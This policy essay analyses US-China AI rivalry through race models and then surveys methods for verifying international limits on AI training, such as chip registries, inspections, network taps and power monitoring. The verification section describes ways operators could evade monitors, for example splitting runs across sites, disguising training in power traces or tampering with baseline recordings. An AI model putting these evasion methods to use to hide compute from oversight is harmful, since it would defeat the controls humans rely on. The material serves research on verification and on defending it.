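The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A country that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone ends up worse off, though nobody wanted a conflict. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

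Defensive and offensive uses of AI are often hard to tell apart. With access to Anthropic's Mythos, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025, but an attacker with the same model could have looked for those flaws first. The motives behind chip policy are just as ambiguous. American officials may restrict chips to protect a military advantage, while Chinese leaders may see an attempt to keep their country poor and weak. When China builds its own chip industry as insurance, American officials may see an attempt to overtake the United States. Reassurance is an attempt to break this cycle through restraint or openness that a hostile government would be unlikely to risk.

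Triolo applied this reasoning to Anthropic's paper. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that the company had not explained how safety talks would survive the diplomatic effects of the tougher restrictions it wanted. He objected to the paper's policies and also to its language, which publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition. American officials could change that language without loosening chip controls.

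In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes several of Anthropic's assumptions. He doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer, and says tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments later want to use the chips to verify agreements. He allows that the controls might still be justified.

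Ding's more basic disagreement with Anthropic is about timing. Anthropic thinks the next two years will be decisive, but Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a temporary lead matters less, and the drawbacks of driving China to build an independent chip industry are greater. Rapid progress in models since May does not settle this, because Ding's argument is mainly about how quickly organisations change the way they work. His argument would weaken if AI systems began to do much of that reorganisation themselves.

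Xiao Qian makes a related argument in a report from Tsinghua CISS. She warns that if governments treat every advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most, and they may mistake a technical failure for an attack. She says both countries share responsibility for reducing the risks, but she asks only Washington to change its mindset. American readers may reasonably want to know what Beijing would do in return.

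Chinese doubts about negotiating from behind challenge the case for a lead more directly. According to *MAD problem* (2026), Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the 19th century, and Chinese officials are wary of deals that might slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status. A bigger American lead might therefore make Beijing more willing to hold talks but less willing to sign anything that limits China.

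Zhao's point is also a problem for supporters of reassurance. If Chinese officials distrust agreements because their country is behind, friendly language will not address the cause. That would require a smaller gap or terms that do not lock in the existing one.

### How a lead and hostility affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

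A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of that outcome to the follower. The follower holds back if

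s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth 0.2. Holding back is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The table uses invented numbers to show how different policies would change the result.

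| Change | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| The lead doubles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Enmity halves | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Tighter controls widen the lead but raise enmity | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Chip sales narrow the lead but lower enmity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Chip sales narrow the lead and barely lower enmity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |

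In this model, safety depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. A chip control makes the race safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity, but nobody has measured either proportion for the controls imposed since 2022. Measures that lower enmity without reducing the lead, such as the change of language Triolo wants, always make the race safer in the model.

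Ding cites the same paper against Anthropic, but the passage he quotes is about the number of competing teams, not the size of the lead. The paper's discussion of the role of enmity supports his argument better.

### When a rival that is behind takes more risks

Armstrong and colleagues model a single moment of choice, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, in which the country that is behind (the laggard) may catch up and either country can wait until it understands the technology better. In each round, a country can hold back, deploy a cautious version of its technology or deploy its most capable version. Deploying the most capable version improves a country's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

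A lead can then increase the danger. Suppose the laggard's best attempt has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. Winning scores 0, losing scores −e and a disaster scores −1. If the leader will otherwise win safely, the laggard expects −e by waiting and −0.2 − 0.5e by trying, so it gambles if e is above 0.4. If it caught up before trying, it might get the same performance from a version it understood well, with a disaster risk of only 5 percent. The example leaves out the laggard's chance of catching up, and including that chance would make waiting more attractive.

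In the full model, which arrangement is safer depends on enmity multiplied by p, the chance that one attempt with the laggard's weaker technology ends the race, in either victory or disaster. In the table, δ is the risk of disaster from a cautious deployment.

| Enmity × p | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|
| 2δ or less | Neither: both countries wait until the technology is safe |
| Above 2δ, up to a higher threshold | One country clearly ahead |
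| Above the higher threshold | The two countries level |

These conditions hold when cautious deployment carries little risk, full deployment carries a moderate risk, and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns when they ran calculations for a wider range of cases. They also found that risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to have a real chance even if it cuts corners. That supports Anthropic's preference for a long lead over a short one, as long as Chinese developers couldn't threaten the leader with weaker models.

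China looks more like a capable laggard. After the September summit, McGuire said it was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA. How much the Chinese government would lose by finishing second is less clear. Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, closer to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons, according to *MAD problem*. If China's leaders agree, enmity is fairly low and an American lead may be the safer arrangement. But if American policy convinces them that second place means subordination, that lead becomes more dangerous. On the American side, Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April that failing to win in AI would mean "game over" for the United States.

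Stafford and colleagues advise against treating their results as a reason to widen or narrow the gap between rivals. In their model, changing the gap can raise or lower risk, but greater enmity never lowers it. They therefore think governments may do better to reduce hostility or discourage both rivals from deploying an especially risky technology.

Even safety improvements can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, players deploy their most capable technology at every stage if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 percent. Above 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither player ever deploys it. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the risk is low enough, further improvements always help.

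*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact that combines a lead with reassurance. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. An American lead could therefore be too small or too large for such a bargain.

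### What would make a leader slow down

A lead improves safety only if the leader slows down to let safety research catch up. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. In their model, the risk of disaster rises as AI capabilities move further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

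The outcome depends on the size of that risk, λ, on how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, α, and on how fast its rival's progress lowers them, β. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between those values, both racing and pacing are possible.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The thresholds are then 0.5 and 1, so at a risk of 0.9, which lies between them, either outcome can occur. In one example, a firm slightly ahead of its rival keeps pace with safety research until the rival catches up. If both firms then keep pace with it, they avoid disaster indefinitely. If the rival races the whole time, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. The risk and the lead are the same in both cases, but the leader expects different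 behavior from its rival. Reassurance tries to change that expectation.

In the pacing outcome, the leader lets its rival catch up before the two proceed together. In the future Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is still growing, which gives China less reason to restrain itself.

Openness might help each side predict the other. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two governments exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on the capabilities of companies' unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. But Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. When enmity between teams is at its maximum, risk is highest if every team knows all the teams' capabilities,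 since teams that discover they are nearly level take fewer precautions.

These findings are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with no agreement, while Fudenberg and Koh describe restraint that depends on each firm being able to respond to the other's cheating. Exchanging information about their most advanced models would therefore benefit Washington and Beijing more after they agree on some form of restraint than before.

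### How large the American lead is

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In May, Anthropic said the gap was "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Mallaby, who favours easing the controls, put it at about six months. People who want opposite policies therefore largely agree on the size of the lead, which is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic has in mind.

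The US lead has stayed roughly this size for three years under Washington's chip controls. Critics take this as evidence that the controls achieve little. Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so better enforcement would widen the gap. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, and an average since 2023 can hide a recent change. The widening gap in chip production is a reason to expect a longer lead, but the gap between models has not visibly widened yet.

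*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a lead would last if the country in front stopped. In a scenario borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so in this example the leader's compute advantage nearly triples the time it can pause before being caught.

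Gan fits the model so that a year's pause for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Both percentages are judgments taken from the scenario, so the example shows why a lead might matter but not how much. He also finds that some American rules that slow AI development could raise the global risk if China kept racing, because China might catch up just as the systems became most dangerous.

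### Whether laboratories use a lead to slow down

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Its lead probably made this worthwhile, since withholding Mythos would have achieved little if anyone could already download an equally capable Chinese model. But delaying a release is different from pausing the development of more capable models.

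Anthropic weakened its commitment to pausing development in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself on dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

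The change fits the theory that developers need a lead before they can exercise restraint, which Anthropic's managers evidently believe. It also shows that a national lead may contribute little to that restraint, because Anthropic's closest competitor is usually another American company. A ban on chip sales to China could put every American laboratory two years ahead of every Chinese one without putting Anthropic any further ahead of OpenAI.

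*Racing to the Precipice* has the same implication, because in its model the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, whatever that team's nationality. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.6, enmity is 0.6, and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster in the model is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses another illustrative model to estimate the effect of competition between companies. In the model, three laboratories racing for commercial leadership take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If all three follow a common rule on how much compute they may devote to research, they take 69 months. If only one follows the rule, the delay is much shorter because its rivals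 slow down only part of the way.

The US government could set such a rule, and a lead over China would make it easier to accept, but so far the government has not set one. Trump's September 2026 accord with six technology companies commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race in his model. In Anthropic's account of a successful 2028, American laboratories release dramatically more capable models and democracies have "breathing room" to set rules, but the account includes no plan for the laboratories to slow down.

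Fear of losing can also lead governments to accept dangers they would otherwise reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

### Why Beijing agreed to talk in 2026

The American lead does not explain why talks resumed in 2026, although Bessent's remark implies that China agreed to talks because it was behind. China had also agreed to AI talks in 2023 and to a second round in 2024, and in October 2025 Xi and Trump agreed in Busan to "work together" on AI. The United States was ahead throughout, including in 2025, when no official safety dialogue took place.

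Alarm about the technology explains the timing better. According to *MAD problem*, Chinese state media were at first sceptical of Mythos, then described its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". In late April Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at the US Capitol and called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI. Washington was alarmed too, and began considering government vetting of new models after taking a largely hands-off approach. Some Americans doubt China's sincerity. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests its concern is a performance to make the United States look bad.

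Chinese alarm about AI is hard to separate from a sense of weakness, because Mythos showed both that AI was dangerous and that an American company had built such a system first. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. He could have meant that both countries should control such weapons, or that China needed one of its own.

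The trade truce best explains the form of the talks, because it gave Chinese officials reasons to keep meeting Bessent whatever they thought of AI. Beijing also gave up little by taking part, since the talks have required no limits on Chinese models. If the American lead gave Washington real leverage, China should by now have offered something it refused when talks began in 2024. The only new commitments, on warnings and on human involvement in military decisions, are loosely worded and apply equally to both countries. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

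## How an agreement on large AI training could be checked

Each government will want to check that the other is keeping to a limit on AI training, whether China accepts the limit in return for chips or because it fears the technology. Most proposals would do this by counting compute. Training also needs data and algorithms, but a developer can copy those in secret. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that very few firms can make, and a large training run needs so many of them in one place that outsiders can find the building.

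*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the approach that later proposals build on. Its title refers to a language model from Google's DeepMind laboratory. The approach is meant to make governments highly confident that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips to break agreed rules, without monitoring consumer computers or requiring developers to reveal their models and data.

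### The arithmetic of a large run

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple formula for the compute a customer has used:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit in two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second but averages only 40 percent of that because it often waits for data, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run at the limit would therefore need about 290,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site would need about 400 megawatts (MW).

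The speed and power figures are assumed round numbers. Chips twice as fast would halve the number needed, though each would probably draw more power.

### What a large site shows to outsiders

Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but a 400 MW site is 40 times that threshold.

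A power company supplying a large AI training site would see a large load that barely changes between day and night. This would not prove that the customer was training AI, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW. Foreign inspectors would also need the utility's records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

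Chip suppliers would notice an order for 290,000 chips. They know who bought the chips and where they went, but not what the buyer is computing, and they can lose track of chips that the buyer resells.

### How a run can slip under the threshold

The table uses the same assumptions for smaller runs.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
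|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | A data centre with conspicuous cooling |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | A building with chillers like a hospital's |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | About three shipping containers |

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellite monitoring alone could not verify compliance with that limit.

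A developer could also make a large run less visible. Spreading 10²⁷ FLOP over a year instead of 100 days cuts the requirement to about 79,000 chips and 110 MW. Splitting the 100-day run among 41 sites would keep each site below 10 MW. Developers normally put a run's chips together because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but new training methods need less communication.

More efficient algorithms weaken a compute threshold even if nobody cheats. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a model as capable as the one the agreement banned would need only 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 11,000 chips and 15 MW for 100 days. The governments would have to lower the limit to keep covering such models, and each reduction would extend the agreement to smaller sites that are harder to find.

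After the main training run, developers improve a model through post-training, which includes letting it attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. A model whose main run stayed below the limit could therefore gain dangerous abilities later. This work is easy to split across sites because the attempts do not depend on one another. For these reasons, the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Inspectors might struggle to enforce it, since a model generating practice answers behaves much like one answering customers.

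### Registering chips

A registry would track every advanced chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a known data centre. Owners would declare the chips they already had. If the registry covered every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

Epoch AI, a private research group, has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. If one organisation held all of these, and they were as fast as the chips in the example, it could do three training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once. But they are probably scattered among many owners.

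Chip registries can fail because of false declarations, theft in transit and smuggling, and they record who owns a chip, not who is using it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud companies add up each customer's compute from billing records and logs. A customer could stay under a compute limit by dividing its work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information.

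### Inspecting sites

Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips with the registry, trace the cables and install cameras. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, many of the best technical checks do not yet work, but inspectors' access to the building can often replace them. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a fallback for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which is to switch them off and keep checking that they stay off. This would work with existing technology, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

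Inspections are hard to rely on because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or serving a chatbot, and an operator can change the job within minutes of the inspectors' departure. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods might carry over to AI. The agency's inspectors can weigh nuclear material and take samples for traces of it, but a finished computation leaves no such traces once the operator has cleared the chips' memory. Permanent inspectors would see more than visiting ones, but they would also have more chances to learn secrets, and this trade-off between monitoring and secrecy has made arms control rare.

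### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a site's chips, plus their idle time, add up to the chips' total capacity. The 290,000 chips in the example can perform 10²⁷ useful FLOP in 100 days. Suppose the operator declares 7 × 10²⁶ for serving customers and 2 × 10²⁶ for a permitted training run, and says the chips were idle the rest of the time. Inspectors have to establish that the declared jobs needed that much compute and that the chips were idle when the operator says they were.

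If the accounts at a large site are off by 5 percent, the operator could hide a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the level at which two of the proposals would require a licence.

Shavit's design lets inspectors check the training a developer has declared. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors can start from one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training from the record, and see whether they arrive at the following snapshot. They need to repeat only a small part of the run, because the developer does not know in advance which part they will choose.

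A developer might invent data and code that pass such a partial check, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting these forgeries as an unsolved problem. Honest records can also fail the check, because the same calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same result. Even a perfect record of a declared run does not show that the chips were not also used for other work.

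The re-run needs chips that both governments trust and a way to keep the developer's model from leaking. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has demonstrated part of the solution with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Both parties inspected the code before it ran on private data. The test shows that an outsider can sometimes get an answer without seeing the data, though testing is much easier among willing partners than between rival governments.

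### Monitoring the network

The chips in a large training run send each other huge amounts of data, so a device on the cables between them could show whether the traffic matches the declared work. Baker and colleagues think such network taps could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware around them.

Other designs monitor traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors keep the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared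 work to check whether it produces the same output.

Random checks can catch even rare cheating. If the operator has falsified 0.1 percent of its records, checking 3,200 of them at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however many records there are.

The rest of the design means that neither the inspectors nor the operator has to trust a processor that the other controls. Inspectors might fear that the operator will hide messages in the timing of data packets, so the gateway changes the timing. The operator might fear that the gateway will leak its secrets, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

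The gateway would make it hard to send the finished model from a secret run out of the site, but only if guards also stopped anyone from carrying it out on a drive. It would not stop the run itself or help to find undeclared sites. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device, but they estimated that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. It combines network taps with repeated computation, physical monitoring, compute accounting and wiping of the chips' memory. Amodo, a hardware company with a commercial interest in verification, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* a pilot it is building with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals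 and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that, for taps on the cables between chips, it is not yet clear whether the light signal would need amplifying after a splitter divides it.

### Measuring electricity

Inspectors could attach their own meters to a site's power cables so that they don't have to rely on software the operator controls. Researchers published several tests of this idea in autumn 2026.

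Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The software still caught at least 99 percent of runs for each of three disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which mixed small updates to the model into long stretches of inference. A rule that detected the brief dip in power during each update raised that to at least 98 percent.

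Because a verifier cannot anticipate every way of hiding training, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor using only recordings of an H200 GPU's supply current during permitted work. The monitor flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

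Kimpson also found a way to make the monitor miss training. Its alarm threshold was based on about 28 minutes of recordings of permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor no longer detected training that ran alongside inference, and it gave no sign of the failure. Inspectors would therefore have to control the original recordings, which is difficult when the operator controls the chip. He tested one small model on one chip, so the results may not hold for a frontier model on many thousands of chips.

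A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install. Training typically alternates about once a second between intense calculation and a quieter phase when the chips exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator could hide the pattern by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version of this disguise escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

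Recognising training is easier than measuring how much hidden work a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how far an operator could exploit uncertainty about the energy that each operation uses on an Nvidia A100. Suppose the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

- A declared 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the data. The operator can choose data that use the least energy, while inspectors have to allow for the most.
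- The spare 1.09 picojoules pay for about 2.1 hidden operations in a simpler 8-bit format, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Across all the declared work, this hides 0.42 × 2.1, or about 0.90 of the chip's capacity.
- Uncertainty about the chip's idle power hides another 0.26, for a total of 1.16.
- The hidden work also fits in the time available, because the chip is free 58 percent of the time and runs 8-bit operations twice as fast (0.58 × 2 = 1.16).

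In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out that a chip performed more hidden operations than its full capacity for declared work. The attacks that Kimpson and colleagues carried out hid at most 41% of that capacity. If inspectors could repeat the declared work on their own chips, the worst case would fall to about 34%. But they would also need to know the clock speed at which the operator's chip had run, and there is not yet a deployable way to determine it.

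### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal violations that instruments miss, including undeclared sites. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their accounts, and a whistleblower programme could reward and protect staff who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple but are unsure how well either would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected.

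A secret training run is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is 64 percent. With ten, it is 18 percent. A run on 290,000 chips would need a large staff, but a government could tell most of them that the work was legal. It could also threaten their families, so a promise of protection from abroad might not persuade many to speak. The inspected government can also weaken interviews by deciding who is available and coaching them.

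Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, using satellites, intercepted communications, hacking and informants. Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find it hard to verify the results. An agency that showed how it knew about a hidden data centre might lose its source, so it could convince its own government but no one else. The other country would also see hacking as the kind of attack that an AI agreement is supposed to prevent.

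### What is ready, and what needs permission

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could check some AI agreements with existing hardware. Checking rules on how data centres develop models would need new equipment, which they think could take several years of serious effort to produce. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. The table shows where each method stood in late 2026.

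| Method | What the inspected country has to allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW |
| Chip registry | Declarations by owners and records from factories | Private estimates exist, but no shared registry |
| Site inspection | Regular or permanent access | Possible now for counting chips and confirming that they are off |
| Re-running training records | Access to records and snapshots, under secure conditions | Research stage, with forgery unsolved |
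| Network taps | Equipment on the site's data cables | Designs and an early pilot |
| Power meters | Equipment on cables, and control of the original recordings for some versions | Tests on single chips and simulations of whole sites |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Usable with little preparation, but effectiveness unclear |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing, though legal protection would help | Usable with little preparation, but effectiveness unclear |
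| Intelligence | Nothing | In use, with effectiveness mostly secret |

Methods that don't need the other country's permission work best for finding large data centres, but nearly all the methods that show what the chips are doing require access to the site. Washington could therefore monitor a limit on the number of very large Chinese data centres mostly on its own, and Beijing could do the same for American ones. To check a limit on training, both countries would have to admit inspectors or their equipment.

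### The assumption of one chip supplier

Many of these proposals work best if the same companies supply both countries, though few state this as a condition. The clearest case is the registry in *How to Catch a GPU*, which relies on the chokepoints in chip-making. A Chinese factory that needed none of the chokepoint firms would be accountable only to the Chinese government, and the paper does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

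Shavit's snapshots depend on software that the chip's maker would normally install inside it. If Nvidia supplied both countries, China would have to trust an American company, and if each country used its own chips, each would have to trust the other's chips. Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge for features built into chips, and say that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

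The power tests have a similar limit, because Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all measured only Nvidia chips. The estimate that inspectors would cut hidden compute to 0.34 of capacity by repeating the declared work assumes that their chips closely match the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of only 2 to 3 percent among A100s, but calculate that the hidden share could rise to about 0.54 if the inspectors and the operator used chips from different makers.

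The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed depends least on the chip supplier, because it handles ordinary network traffic regardless of which processors the data centre uses. But the secure facility would still have to reproduce the operator's results, probably with the same kind of chips. If a Chinese data centre ran on Huawei chips, the inspectors would then need Huawei chips that they had reason to trust.

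## How separate chip industries change what can be monitored

Inspectors would need to know how many Huawei chips exist before they could ask whether to trust them. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold from its accounts, and its customers have tested how fast the chips run. Foreign governments have to infer the number and speed of Chinese chips from indirect evidence. Smuggled American chips are even harder to count, so a move to domestic production might make some of China's compute easier to estimate.

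### What a common supplier gives a monitor

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes counting AI chips worldwide by combining the published accounts of the American companies Nvidia and AMD with company disclosures and analysts' reports. The export controls made the Chinese part of this count easier, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000, where one H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100.

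The performance of the supplier's chips is also known, whereas estimates for Huawei's differ. Using manufacturers' ratings, ChinaTalk converts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to about 499,000 H100-equivalents. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers found the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100, which would make the same chips equivalent to 390,000 H100s. A monitor could therefore count every chip correctly and still misjudge their total computing power by more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

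A chip supplier keeps some influence after the sale through software and repairs. Nvidia could put a monitoring function, such as the training snapshots in Shavit's design, into an update that owners need for other reasons. But Chinese regulators have publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and they would probably treat such an update as proof that the products are insecure. Nvidia can also stop supplying a customer that refuses to answer questions, but that threat would have no effect on a data centre that buys from Huawei.

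Satellite images can help monitor data centres regardless of who makes the chips, but they give only some indication of power use and don't identify the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 MW for its computing equipment. The estimate combines satellite images, a model of cooling equipment, company disclosures and assumptions about which Ascend chips are inside. If the chips were twice as efficient, the same 170 MW would mean 162,000 H100-equivalents.

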